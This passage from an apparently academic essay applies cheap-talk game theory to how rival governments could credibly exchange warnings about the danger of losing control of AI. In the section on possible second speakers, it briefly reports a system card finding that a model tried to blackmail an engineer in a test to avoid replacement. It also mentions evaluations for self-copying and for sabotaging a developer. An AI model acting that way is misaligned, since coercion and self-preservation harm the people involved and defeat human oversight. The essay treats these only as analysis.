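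Truth-telling can also depend on whether one speaker hears the other first. If the ideals are again (1, 2) and (2, 1) and the evaluator hears the government's report before giving its own, the government can overstate 2t₁ + t₂ by 4, knowing that the evaluator will respond with whatever report suits it best. The outcome is (1.6, 0.8), which is 1.34 from the government's ideal and 0.45 from the evaluator's. Both do better than if they had told the truth, and the receiver is misled. Battaglini shows that truth-telling survives this order of speaking if the two biases are at right angles, as (0, 3) and (4, 0) are. Otherwise the receiver needs each speaker to report without having seen the other's report.

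### When two reports describe something impossible

The range of possible facts is usually limited. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, describe a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare on the advice of two analysts. The left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and the right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would believe the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. But if one of them exaggerates, the two figures may add up to more than the whole budget. No possible state of the world then fits both reports, but the policymaker still has to choose a budget.

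The trouble appears if the danger and the government's strength can only lie between 0 and 1, as in the earlier sections. Suppose the ideals are still (1, 2) and (2, 1), the danger is 0.5 and strength is 0. Truthful reports are then 1 and 0.5. If the government reports 1.75 instead of 1, the receiver's equations give a danger of 1 and a strength of −0.25, which is impossible. If the receiver settles for the nearest possible facts, (1, 0), the government wins 0.5 more caution without giving up any concessions, because the receiver cannot put its strength below 0. The government's distance from its ideal falls from 2.24 to 2.06.

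Ambrus and Takahashi show that there is always another response to an impossible pair of reports that deters both senders if their biases are small, meaning that the lengths of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two possible states. With both issues running from 0 to 1, half that distance is about 0.71. A government with biases of 1/10 and 3/10 has a bias of length 0.32, so the second sender's bias can have a length of up to 0.39, in any direction.

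For large biases, the answer depends on whether the two senders lean in similar directions. If both want the receiver to do more on each issue, the receiver can respond to any contradiction as if both issues were at 0, which neither sender would risk. But if one sender has a bias above 1/2 on both issues and the other wants the receiver to do less on one of them, no response deters both, and full revelation is impossible however small the other sender's bias is. Extra rounds of talk don't make it possible when both biases are large. So when the possible facts are bounded, it helps if the second speaker leans roughly the same way as the first, whereas Battaglini's construction needs the two to lean in different directions.

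A response as drastic as "both issues are at 0" is also implausible when the reports differ only slightly. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore ask which equilibria pass a continuity test, in which nearly identical reports must lead to nearly the same action as identical ones. In the square of possible facts used here, full revelation fails this test whenever one sender wants more on both issues and the other wants less on either, however small the biases.

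Meyer and colleagues show that if any fully revealing equilibrium exists when the biases may be arbitrarily large, then one also exists in which small disagreements bring only small penalties. The receiver can reach it with what they call the min rule. In the square, with two senders that both want more on each issue, the receiver can accept the lower of the two reports on each issue. If one sender is truthful, the other can only pull the receiver's action down, which it doesn't want. The receiver doesn't need to know the size of the biases or their exact directions.

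The min rule, under which the receiver believes the lower of two reports, has the weakness that Battaglini found in its single-issue version. If both senders inflate their reports together, the lower report is inflated too, and neither sender has any reason to return to the truth. Battaglini's questions withstand collusion, but the receiver must know the directions of the senders' biases, and the questions can produce impossible answers. The min rule still works when there are limits on which answers are possible and when the receiver knows the biases only vaguely, but the two senders must be independent of each other.

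Ambrus and Takahashi also have a weaker result that may matter more in practice. Under mild conditions, two senders can convey something useful to the receiver however large their biases are, unless those biases point in exactly opposite directions.

### What the second speaker has to know

Battaglini assumes that both senders know all the facts. When each bias lies along a single issue, however, each sender needs to know only the issue on which the receiver believes it, which is the one on which the other sender is biased. A second speaker is therefore useful to the extent that it knows about the issue the first would misstate. When the biases are tilted, so that each involves both issues, each sender must know both, because the receiver believes it only about a sum such as 2t₁ + t₂.

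In principle, full revelation is possible even if the two biases differ only slightly in direction, but small errors do more harm the closer the biases are to one line. Suppose the biases point towards (1, 2) and (1, 2.1). The receiver would have to work out the facts from t₁ + 2.1t₂ and t₁ + 2t₂, and an error of 0.1 in either report would throw its estimate of strength off by 1 and its estimate of the danger off by about 2. If the biases pointed towards (1, 2) and (2, 1), the same error would shift neither estimate by more than 0.07. Two agencies of one government might have biases as close as those in the first example.

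The effect of noise also depends on its kind. Battaglini's two-issue construction still works if each sender has a small chance of observing something entirely random, because the receiver never checks one report against the other. According to Battaglini's later paper, *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004), full revelation is impossible if noise blurs every observation a little, but the receiver's loss still shrinks towards zero as the observations become sharper. The loss also shrinks as the number of experts grows, even if each expert is poorly informed, as long as their biases are similar.

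Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, object that Battaglini's multi-issue result for senders who observe the facts imperfectly assumes a receiver with no prior idea of where the facts lie. They propose a procedure that works even on one issue. It divides the range of possible facts into 100 small cells and gives each a two-digit code, so that cells with a digit in common lie far apart. One sender reports the first digit and the other reports the second. If one gives a false digit and the other a true one, the receiver ends up at least eight cells from the truth, further than a sender with a modest bias would like. Ambrus and Lu present this as a procedure a receiver could propose, not as a description of how experts talk.

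The codes fail when each observation is slightly blurred, because two honest senders near the border between cells may give digits that don't belong together. Ambrus and Lu then need an impartial mediator or a second round of talk. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* requires an equilibrium to hold up under many different beliefs about the noise. On a single issue, the senders can then reveal only intervals, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and widening the range of facts doesn't help. Consulting two senders with small, opposite biases is still worthwhile.

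Nobody measures the danger of losing control of AI exactly. Two well-informed and sincere bodies could disagree about how grave the same test results are, so a listener that treated every disagreement as evidence of lying would usually punish honest speakers. Only methods that tolerate small differences therefore seem usable for AI. Laboratory experiments could partly answer whether officials would use these methods as the theory requires.

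### Who could be the second speaker on AI danger

To help, a second speaker must know much of what the speaking government knows and have a bias in a different direction. In the running example, the government wants a little more caution from its rival and a lot more concession.

Among possible second speakers, developers come closest to having the knowledge needed, and they probably know more about their own systems than their government does. Their bias is harder to determine. A company that competes with firms in the rival state would like those firms to slow down, which biases it in the same direction as its government. But it also wants to sell its products and avoid regulation, which gives it a reason to understate the danger. In May 2025 the American company Anthropic published a system card (a safety document released with a model) for Claude Opus 4. It reported that in a fictional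 test scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A rival government could take this as an admission against commercial interest or as an advertisement for the model's capabilities, and it can't tell which is right without knowing the direction of the company's bias. If the company's own government can put pressure on it, that government could also make the company repeat the official message, which would defeat the purpose of hearing both.

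Outside evaluators have a clearer bias. People who start organisations to test AI for dangerous abilities tend to want more caution from everyone, and they have little stake in chip exports or military deployments. They resemble the evaluator in the first example, so the model's conclusion applies to them too. A listening government should discount their alarm and give more weight to what they say about how capable the systems are.

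What evaluators know depends on what developers show them. METR, an American non-profit, reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, copying itself or sabotaging its developer. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. Such an arrangement is close to the case where one sender sees the other's report first, and it makes a pact between them easier to keep. Because METR disclosed the review, listeners can at least allow for it. An evaluator of commercial models may also know nothing about military ones.

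Government AI institutes can have excellent access, but they answer to the same leaders as the diplomats, so their bias runs in almost the same direction. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. The tests may have been sound, but Beijing would expect an American institute to find American systems better, just as Washington would expect a Chinese institute to favor Chinese ones. If such an institute backed up its own government's statement about the danger, the rival would learn little more than it had from the statement.

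Unlike government institutes, an international scientific panel can have members with no shared interest in either state's concessions. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had an advisory panel with members nominated by some thirty countries, including the United States and China. But the report summarises published research, so it doesn't cover what a government privately knows about failed safeguards. A panel can tell a listener how grave the danger is in general, which the listener could mostly find out for itself. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who faces a similar choice between an adviser who shares the leader's views but has imprecise information and a more biased one who knows more. In the case of AI, the well-informed candidates are the developers.

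Third states vary more. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025 for researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere. As a small state that trades with both rivals, Singapore has good reason to want caution from each and little reason to want either to give way to the other, so its bias is usefully different from theirs. But it has no access to either side's most capable systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, but Britain is an ally of the United States, and Beijing would expect it to share the American bias.

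Candidates with more access to the systems seem to be less independent, because developers and governments decide who sees the systems and prefer people they trust to be discreet. A third state or an evaluator would be a far better second speaker if both rivals gave it the same access and it reported to each without either seeing the text beforehand. Failing that, if a government hears warnings of a grave danger from both its rival and an evaluator in the rival's country, it can assume that both want it to be more cautious and use the lower of their two estimates. This protects it against exaggeration by either one, but not if the two have agreed to exaggerate.

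## The case from bargaining: a false demand can cost a state what it wants more

When no independent second speaker is available, bargaining gives a government another reason to believe its rival. In Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy wanted to convince the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. He told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos," although the two governments were still negotiating over Laos. Trager (2011), in *Multidimensional Diplomacy*, argues that states can learn from cheap talk in negotiations like these, because a state that bluffs over one issue may lose a peaceful chance to get something it wants more.

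### Two states, two issues and a choice of concessions

Trager (2010), in the draft *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, gives the model in full. The sender speaks first and names the issues it would fight for. The receiver then concedes issue 1, issue 2, both or neither, and the sender decides whether to go to war. ("War" can also mean that the sender rejects the receiver's offer and leaves without an agreement.)

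The sender is talking about its own resolve, and Fearon found that such announcements reveal nothing when only one issue is at stake. Each issue has either a high or a low value to each state, and only that state knows which. In peace, a state gets g minus the value of any issue it loses. In war, it gets f, whatever the issues are worth. The sender would rather fight than lose a high-value issue, but it would rather lose two low-value issues than fight.

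In Trager's example, g is 50 and f is 20 for both states. A low-value issue is worth 5 to either state, and a high-value issue is worth 35 to the sender and 15 to the receiver. Each issue has a 40 per cent chance of being low-value to each state, independently of the others. Before anyone speaks, the receiver therefore thinks there is a 36 per cent chance that the sender would fight unless it won both issues.

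In the informative equilibrium, a sender that would fight for only one issue says so. The receiver concedes that issue and keeps the other, because even a receiver that values the conceded issue highly gets 35 this way and only 20 from war. If the sender claims it would fight for both, the receiver concedes both or neither, because a sincere sender would still fight if it got only one. The receiver refuses only if it values both issues highly, which happens 36 per cent of the time. The sender's expected payoffs are given below.

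| What the sender would really fight for | Says "only issue 1" | Says "only issue 2" | Says "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 only | 45 | 20 | 39.2 |
| Issue 2 only | 20 | 45 | 39.2 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 45 | 45 | 46.4 |

A sender that would fight only for issue 1 gets a payoff of 45 by saying so. If it claims both, it has a 64 per cent chance of winning everything and a 36 per cent chance of a war over issue 1, for an average payoff of 39.2. Lying is worse because the sender risks issue 1, which it could have had for certain, for a chance at an issue it barely wants.

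The sender that would fight for neither issue does lie. It claims it would fight for both, because it can back down if the receiver refuses. Since 36 per cent of senders make this claim sincerely and 16 per cent are bluffing, the receiver puts the probability that the claim is true at 36/52, or 69 per cent. Trager proves that some bluffing of this kind is unavoidable, because a sender that admitted it would fight for nothing would get nothing, so it always prefers to imitate a sender that the receiver believes.

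Talk like this prevents wars. In the example, war breaks out only when both states value both issues highly, about 13 per cent of the time. Without talk, Trager has the receiver concede one issue and hope that it was the right one, unless it cares little about either. That leads to war about half the time. (Some receivers in the example are exactly indifferent between this and conceding both, and if they all conceded both, the figure without talk would be 22 per cent.)

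### When the receiver fully believes a claim to fight for both

Trager finds that the receiver can sometimes be certain that a sender claiming both issues means it. This happens when the receiver is likely to stand firm.

Suppose the receiver would now rather fight than concede an issue it values highly, and that it has a 40 per cent chance of being willing to give up each issue. A sender that claims both gets them only if the receiver is willing to give up both, so its chance of getting them is 16 per cent. A sender that claims one has a 40 per cent chance of getting it. For a sender that would fight for neither, claiming both is worth 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 and claiming one is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it no longer bluffs about both. A sender that would fight for one issue does better still by claiming only that one. Only a sender that would fight for both claims both, so the receiver knows the claim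 is true.

If the chance of yielding on each issue were 60 per cent, the bluff would be worth 3.6 and the modest claim 3, so senders would bluff again. When the sender's two low values are equal, as here, the claim to both issues is fully credible if the receiver is less than 50 per cent likely to yield on at least one of them. The sender must also be likely enough to be resolved, or the receiver would not yield even to its modest claims.

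The bluffers now demand only one concession, the one the receiver is more likely to make. So the receiver fully believes a demand for the harder concession but has some doubt about a demand for the easier one. Trager applies this to Berlin. The United States could probably have gained something in Laos or on a nuclear test ban by compromising on Berlin, and the Soviets knew it had passed up those gains to insist on the concession they were least willing to make.

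### How a softer receiver can make war more likely

Without communication, war becomes less likely as the receiver becomes more willing to give way, but Trager finds that with communication the risk can suddenly rise.

In his illustration, as the chance that the receiver would yield on issue 1 rises from 10 to 70 per cent, the probability of war falls from 78 to 73 per cent without talk and from 73 to 43 per cent with it. (The draft puts the chance that the receiver would fight for issue 2 at 60 per cent, but the model produces these figures only if it is 40 per cent.) When the chance of yielding rises a little above 70 per cent, the probability of war with talk jumps from about 40 per cent to over 60.

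The jump comes from a sender that would fight only for issue 2. Issue 1 is worth 8 to it in this illustration. An honest demand gets it 50 − 8 − 20 = 22 more than war if the receiver yields on issue 2. Claiming both gets it 30 more than war, but only if the receiver also yields on issue 1. Once the receiver is more than 22/30, or 73 per cent, likely to yield on issue 1, the sender does better by claiming both. The receiver then cannot tell whether a sender that claims both needs issue 1, so it concedes only issue 2, and the senders that did need both go to war. War is still less likely than it would be without talk.

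Babbling is an equilibrium here too. Trager connects it to an argument by the political scientist James Morrow that a rival may take an offer to trade one issue for another as a sign of weakness. If both sides expect that reaction, neither will make such an offer, so neither will see evidence that the expectation was wrong.

### What else deters a false claim

In the two-issue model, a liar risks losing something in the same negotiation. In two neighbouring theories it risks something else.

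Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, considers a single issue but allows the receiver to do more than yield or stand firm. It can also arm, mobilise or find allies, and having done so it may attack. In 1876 Germany told Russia privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality in a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Both governments understood that this might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's enemy. Germany warned Russia anyway, and Russia believed it. In Trager's numerical example, a threat raises the receiver's belief that the sender would fight from 14 to 31 per cent, because a sender with little resolve would not risk provoking the receiver's preparations. (The inputs as printed imply that no sender would fight at all, so the figures are best read as illustrative. The general result does not depend on them.)

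A state may also withhold an honest threat because it would prompt the receiver to prepare. If the receiver is likely to prepare and unlikely to yield, a resolved sender does better to hide its intentions and strike without warning, even if the receiver would have yielded to a threat. Trager suggests Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as an example, since a threat would probably have led Iraq to mobilise its air defences. A government willing to stop a rival's AI project by force might stay silent for the same reason, so its silence would not show that it was unconcerned.

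In *The Might of the Pen*, the political scientist Anne Sartori (2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly, with different things at stake each time. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate for a while and less likely to get what it wants, so a state may concede a minor dispute to be believed in a major one later. Trager recounts one of her cases, in which President Johnson distinguished American interests in Czechoslovakia from those in Berlin in 1968. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have given the United States a reputation for bluffing and made its stand on Berlin less credible.

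Statistical evidence supports the assumption that states remember each other's conduct. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that a state's past actions are closely connected to whether others later start disputes with it. But that study is about reputations for resolve, and a state can have one without having a reputation for honesty.

Sartori's mechanism also depends on bluffs being discovered. A state that threatens war and then does nothing reveals its bluff, but a state that exaggerates the danger of losing control of AI may never be found out, because if no accident happens it can say that caution prevented one. Reputation therefore seems a weaker safeguard against false statements about this danger than against empty threats. Trager's two-issue mechanism works even between states that will never negotiate again, because the liar loses something immediately.

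### Talk that selects an outcome, and talk that two audiences hear

Kristopher Ramsay's 2011 model of diplomacy gives talk a different role. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) groups it with work that treats negotiation as a double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade only if the prices are compatible. Such a game has several equilibria even if nobody speaks, and what the parties say beforehand can determine which one they play. This role for talk depends on the game having several equilibria, a condition Trager's own models don't need.

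*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, a 1989 paper by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, shows that a sender can sometimes be credible in public when it would not be in private, because the loss from misleading one listener can outweigh the gain from misleading the other. Suppose a government gains 3 if its rival believes that the danger of losing control of AI is grave, whether or not it is. In a closed meeting, the government will always say the danger is grave. Now suppose that its own legislature is also listening and will restrict domestic AI companies if it believes the claim. The government gains 1 from those restrictions if the danger is grave and loses 4 if it is mild. A government that knows the danger is mild would therefore lose 1 overall by exaggerating in public, so it tells the truth. A second audience can also discourage honesty, as when a government that would admit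 a failed safeguard privately denies it publicly to avoid alarming investors.

### Trade talks as counter-evidence

Trager's mechanism depends on states admitting which issues they would give up. Trade negotiators often find this hard, according to *Communication and Credibility in Multilateral Negotiations* (Parízek, 2016), a study of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its Doha round, which began in 2001 and had settled little by 2015. Parízek argues that a minister can make a position credible by committing to it publicly, because voters and industries at home will punish a retreat. This is easy for a country that cares mainly about agriculture. The minister of a country with important interests in farming, manufacturing and services stays vague, because a public commitment would reveal which of them the country was prepared to sacrifice.

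Parízek coded 354 statements that ministers made at the eight WTO ministerial conferences between 1996 and 2011. His analysis covers 42 states and the European Union. For each, he added up the statements that committed the speaker to a position, giving stronger commitments more weight. He measured how widely its interests were spread with the index

1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …),

where each s is the share of its statements devoted to one issue. A state that talks about a single issue scores 0, and one that divides its attention equally among four issues scores 0.75.

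States with more widely spread interests made fewer commitments, even after Parízek controlled for democracy, level of development and the size of the economy. A rise of 0.1 in the index, roughly the difference between Argentina and Germany, goes with about half as many commitments. (Parízek's figure of a 70 per cent fall mistakes a coefficient on a logarithmic scale for a percentage.) The result holds when he adds controls for EU membership, bargaining leverage and the make-up of exports.

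This is indirect evidence against the idea that adding issues to an agenda always helps. Parízek counted public commitments, which are costly by design, and did not measure whether other governments believed them. He also took the commitments and the spread of interests from the same speeches. A minister who talks at length about one issue has more room for strong language about it, which alone could produce part of the correlation.

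The study matters more for Trager's theory as a warning about domestic audiences. In private, a government can say that it would give up one industry's demands to secure another's without either industry hearing it. If it expects the conversation to leak, it has the same reason to be vague as Parízek's ministers. Governments negotiating over AI answer to chip makers, AI developers and armed forces, and each would object to hearing that its interests came second.

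### Which AI demands can be traded

Export controls, access to chips and limits on military deployments fit the model fairly well, because one government can concede them to another and the two sides probably value them differently. Suppose a government wants its rival to relax chip controls and to keep AI systems out of certain weapons, but would walk away only over chips. If it claims both are essential, it may lose a deal on chips that it could have had by asking only for that. Its rival can therefore learn something from a demand for chips alone, especially if the rival is known to be reluctant to relax the controls.

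Trager notes that treating the issues as unrelated is least realistic when they are similar, because a state willing to concede on one may then seem willing to concede on the other. A government that expects AI to decide the military balance will care more about both chips and deployments, so if it admits it could do without one, its rival may think it would also concede on the other.

The danger of losing control doesn't fit the model, because neither government can concede it to the other. A rival that gives up territory or relaxes a restriction loses something the other side gains, but one that keeps its own AI systems under control also protects itself. It can, however, concede a particular precaution, such as delaying the training of a more capable system.

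The threat to walk away also works differently when the issue is safety. In Trager's model, the value of war doesn't depend on the issues in dispute, so a state can prefer a breakdown to losing an issue it cares about. A government that is refused chips can retaliate or build up its own industry. But if its rival refuses to take precautions, leaving the talks doesn't make the rival's laboratories safer, and it may end any exchange of warnings. So the more a government fears an accident, the less believable its threat to walk out over safety becomes.

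A government can drop a demand for chips that its rival was likely to grant and ask instead for delays in training, which shows that the delays matter to it. But the rival can't tell whether the government fears an accident or wants a competitor to fall behind. Offering to accept the same delay would help the rival tell which it is. A government that only wanted to gain ground would have little use for an equal delay, while one that feared an accident in either country would benefit from both countries' delays. The offer is credible only to the extent that the rival could accept it and check that the delay was happening, since otherwise a government could propose equal delays and secretly keep training.

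## The case that words on a shared danger give away too much on the contested issue

A government that offers to delay its own training for as long as its rival does may show that it fears an accident, but the rival may also infer that the government's programme has run into trouble. This is spillover, in which a statement on one issue changes what the receiver believes about another. Levy and Razin (2007) argue in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that spillover limits how much a single sender can credibly say. An earlier version, their 2004 working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, explains the geometry more fully.

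### How the estimate slides along the line of conflict

The two issues can be drawn as a map on which the danger of losing control increases from west to east and the sender's strength increases from south to north. Each point is one possible combination of facts. The receiver wants its action to match the true point, while the sender wants the action to be some distance away, always in the same direction. The line of conflict runs through the true point in that direction. If the sender has no bias on the danger but wants the receiver to concede more than the sender's strength warrants, the line of conflict runs from south to north. For a sender that gives both issues equal weight, the direction of agreement is at right angles to the line of conflict, so here it runs from west to east.

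Suppose the receiver could choose only points on a road running west to east. The sender's ideal lies due north of the facts, so the point on the road nearest to that ideal is also the point nearest to the facts. The sender would willingly report how far east the facts lie, however large its bias.

But the receiver can choose a point off the road. Once it knows that the facts lie on a particular north–south line, it does best to choose the average of the possible facts on that line. If graver dangers usually go with greater strength, that average is further north on eastern lines than on western ones, so a report of a graver danger also moves the receiver's estimate north, which is what the sender wants.

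The temptation to exploit this depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a false report would misstate the danger by 1 unit and move the estimate of strength 0.1 units north. If the sender's ideal is 3 units north of the truth, the report reduces its squared loss on strength from 9 to 8.41, which doesn't make up for the loss of 1 on the danger. If its ideal is 100 units north, the same report reduces its loss on strength by almost 20. Levy and Razin compare the preferences of a sender with a very large bias to a lexicographic ordering. The sender first looks for the report that moves the estimate furthest along the line of conflict, and it considers the direction of agreement only to break a tie.

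When the bias is very large, credible messages must therefore all leave the receiver with almost the same estimate of strength, which has to be the one it held before anyone spoke. If expected strength rises steadily with the danger, no useful set of messages can do this. Wherever the messages divide low danger from high danger, average strength is higher on the high-danger side, and a sender with a large enough bias will claim that the danger is high whatever the facts.

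### What Levy and Razin prove

The published article assumes dictionary-like preferences. Levy and Razin (2007), in *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"*, extend the result to a broad family of losses, including weighted squared losses, and allow the facts to take any value. Their result depends on how the receiver's estimate of where the facts lie along the line of conflict changes with their position along the direction of agreement. If this estimate crosses its overall average k times, then for a large enough bias the receiver almost always takes one of at most k actions. A steadily rising estimate crosses once, so the receiver almost always takes the same action and learns almost nothing. The theorem shows that a large enough bias exists, but not how large it must be.

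The working paper makes the stronger claim that, once the bias is large enough, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence, and that a slight change in the distribution of facts, the sender's weights or the direction of its bias would remove them.

That claim seems too strong. The proof assumes that a sender midway between two of the receiver's actions is indifferent between them, which need not be true even when the bias is enormous. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, the two issues are independent and equally weighted, and the sender has a bias of 1/4 on the first and 1 on the second. If both biases are ten times as large, the sender can still choose between two credible messages. One leads to estimates of 0.12 on the first issue and 0.59 on the second, and the other leads to 0.61 and 0.47. These are close to the estimates at the original biases, and they hardly change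 if both biases grow another tenfold. This is consistent with the published theorem, which allows up to three actions here because the receiver's estimate crosses its average three times.

In other cases the working paper's pessimism is justified. Suppose the sender has the same bias b on two independent issues but cares more about one of them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's limits on how unequal the weights may be fit the formula

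(b + 1/4) / (b − 1/4).

The formula gives a limit of 1.11 at a bias of 5 and 1.05 at a bias of 10. A government with a bias that large would have to care almost equally about the two issues for its rival to believe how it ranks them.

Levy and Razin accept that talk about two issues together can be credible when biases are moderate. In one of their examples the biases are 0.3 and 0.4, each too large for a credible statement on that issue alone. The sender can still say which issue has the higher value, after adjusting for the unequal biases, and the receiver's estimates become either 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.40 and 0.60. They add that this equilibrium holds under small changes in the biases, the weights or the distribution.

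### An example with correlated issues

The following example doesn't come from Levy and Razin. Let x₁ be the danger of losing control and x₂ the sender's strength. Each has a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is r, so if a receiver learns x₁, its best estimate of x₂ is r times x₁. The sender has no bias on the danger and a bias of B on strength.

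Suppose the receiver believes whatever the sender reports about the danger. If the report is m, the receiver chooses m on issue 1 and rm on issue 2. The sender's loss is

(m − x₁)² + (rm − x₂ − B)²,

which is smallest when

m = (x₁ + r(x₂ + B)) / (1 + r²).

If r is 0, the sender's best report is x₁, the truth, whatever the value of B. If r is 0.5, B is 4 and both true values are 0, its best report is 1.6. The sender overstates the danger by more than one and a half standard deviations even though it has no bias on the danger. Its loss is 12.8 with this report and would be 16 with the truth. If the receiver learns to subtract 1.6 from every report, the sender will report 3.2, and each further correction will raise the report again.

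The direction of the lie depends on the sign of the correlation. At r = −0.5 the same sender would report −1.6. A government would have this incentive if its rival took a grave danger as a sign of poor engineering rather than of powerful systems. So to discount a rival's statement, a listener has to know which inference the rival expects it to draw.

Vaguer statements hardly help. Suppose the sender has only two messages. A straight line then separates the facts that go with each message. The sender must be indifferent between the messages everywhere on that line, so the line must be at right angles to the one joining the receiver's two estimates. With correlated normal variables of equal spread, this happens only if the messages concern the sum x₁ + x₂ or the difference x₁ − x₂, and the sender is biased on both. With r = 0.5 and B = 4, its best option is to admit that the sum is extremely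 low when that is true, which happens less than once in a million cases. An informative equilibrium therefore exists, as it may when the facts are unbounded, but the admission is too rare to be useful.

### When a correlation does no harm

Now give the sender the same bias, B, on both issues. When the issues are independent, such a sender can report the difference between them exactly, and a correlation doesn't change that. A receiver that believes a report of D chooses D/2 on issue 1 and −D/2 on issue 2, whatever r is. The sender's loss is

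(D/2 − x₁ − B)² + (−D/2 − x₂ − B)².

The effects of B on the two terms cancel, so the loss is smallest when D = x₁ − x₂, for any B and any r below 1.

On the map, the line of conflict now runs north-east, because the sender wants more of both. When the issues are symmetric, ranking them informs the receiver about their difference but not about their sum, which the sender wants to inflate, so the receiver's estimate doesn't move along that line. This explains how Chakraborty and Harbaugh can allow any correlation that treats the issues alike, while Levy and Razin find that correlation is destructive.

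A high correlation still leaves the sender less to say. When the receiver learns the difference, its expected loss on each issue falls from 1 to (1 + r)/2. The reduction is one half if the issues are independent, one quarter if r is 0.5, and one twentieth if r is 0.9.

The problem returns when the biases are unequal. With r at 0.5 and two messages, the sender can claim that the issue on which it is less biased is higher only when the difference between the issues is large enough to outweigh its preference for the other claim. How often this happens depends on the gap between the two biases, not their overall size.

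| Gap between the biases (in standard deviations) | How often the sender can credibly put the less biased issue first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 2 |
| 0.4 | 1 time in 7 |
| 1 | about 1 time in 100 |
| 2 | about 1 time in 80,000 |

The two sides also differ in how they think a conflict grows. Levy and Razin increase both biases while holding their ratio fixed, so biases of 4 and 4.4 become 40 and 44, and the gap grows from 0.4 to 4. If both biases instead rose by the same amount, to 40 and 40.4, the sender could say as much as before. It is hard to know in general which case better describes a worsening rivalry. A race that makes each government want more concessions, without changing how much caution it wants from the other, would widen the gap.

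### The reply from Chakraborty and Harbaugh

Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe their result and Levy and Razin's as complementary, differing in "the order of quantifiers". They show that, for a bias of any size, a ranking is credible if the asymmetry between the issues is small enough. Levy and Razin show that, for a given asymmetry, a large enough bias can prevent nearly all credible talk. Both findings can hold, and a pair of governments could be in either situation.

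Their other reply, that a large enough set of issues will always include a comparable pair, answers the objection less well because it applies only when the issues are independent, which rules out spillover. Issues that all depend on how capable a country's AI systems are would not be independent.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) acknowledge Levy and Razin's result that symmetry can be necessary. Their own finding that a tiny penalty for lying would keep a heavily biased sender honest requires the sender's loss to be the plain distance between the receiver's action and the sender's ideal. The messages must also not change the receiver's estimate of whatever the sender wants to inflate.

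The normal example with a bias only on strength has a message of this kind. The sender reports x₁ − r·x₂, which is how grave the danger is compared with what a country of its strength would normally face. This quantity is uncorrelated with strength, so the receiver leaves its estimate of strength at 0 and takes the reported number as its estimate of the danger. Suppose r is 0.5, the danger is 0 and the sender's strength is 1. The honest report is −0.5, but the sender wants the receiver to believe the true danger, 0, and is tempted to report that instead. With B at 4, the lie reduces the distance from the sender's ideal from 5.025 to 5, and with B at 40 it reduces the distance by only 0.003.

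The argument is weaker if losses grow with the square of the distance, as they do in most of the models so far. The same lie then reduces the sender's loss by 0.25 at every value of B, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that their result would require a penalty for lying that grows with the bias. The sender and receiver must also know, and agree on, the danger that a country of a given strength would normally face. Two governments that know little about each other's laboratories may not have such a benchmark.

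### What the listener could do about it

Part of the problem is that the receiver is free to act on whatever it learns. Levy and Razin point out that if the receiver could commit in advance to choosing only among actions along the direction of agreement, the sender would have no reason to distort its report. In the normal example with a bias only on strength, a receiver that promised to keep its action on issue 2 at 0, whatever it heard, would learn x₁ exactly, and its expected loss would fall from 2 with no talk to 1. With r at 0.5, the loss would fall further, to 0.75, if the receiver could also use x₁ to estimate strength, but the sender would not tell the truth if it expected that. But on a single issue, such a promise doesn't help when the conflict is large.

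For two governments, this would mean promising that nothing said in talks on AI accidents would influence export controls or military planning. Levy and Razin doubt that politicians can usually make such promises, because politicians leave office and outsiders find it hard to infer a committee's reasons from its decision. A government could keep what it hears within a small safety body, but the other side would find it hard to check that the military had not seen it.

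A second speaker helps for a related reason. In Battaglini's construction, the receiver already knows the disputed issue from the other sender's report, so the first sender's words can't shift its estimate on that issue. Levy and Razin stress that this depends on both senders knowing exactly the same facts. They expect the limits they found to apply again when several senders each have imperfect information, or when the receiver has imperfect information of its own, as a government with an intelligence service does. The working paper offers both claims as conjectures.

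### The size of the bias and the strength of the correlation

How much two governments can say to each other about a shared danger then depends on quantities that the theory doesn't supply, including how much each side wants beyond what the other would willingly give. If the bias is only on strength and the true values are both 0, the exaggeration in the normal example is rB/(1 + r²). With r at 0.1 and B at 1, it is about 0.1 standard deviations, too small to matter much to a listener. With r at 0.5 and B at 4, it is 1.6, enough to make a routine problem look like an emergency.

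The other quantity is the correlation between the danger and the sender's strength. In the running example, the biases are 1/10 on the danger and 3/10 on strength, and the gap of 1/5 is about 0.7 standard deviations when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the normal example, a sender with a gap of 0.7 standard deviations could credibly rank the danger above its own strength about one time in 10 if the two were independent, one time in 22 if their correlation were 0.5 and one time in 2,500 if it were 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the two issues are almost a single issue, and the sender again has trouble being believed because it always wants a higher estimate.

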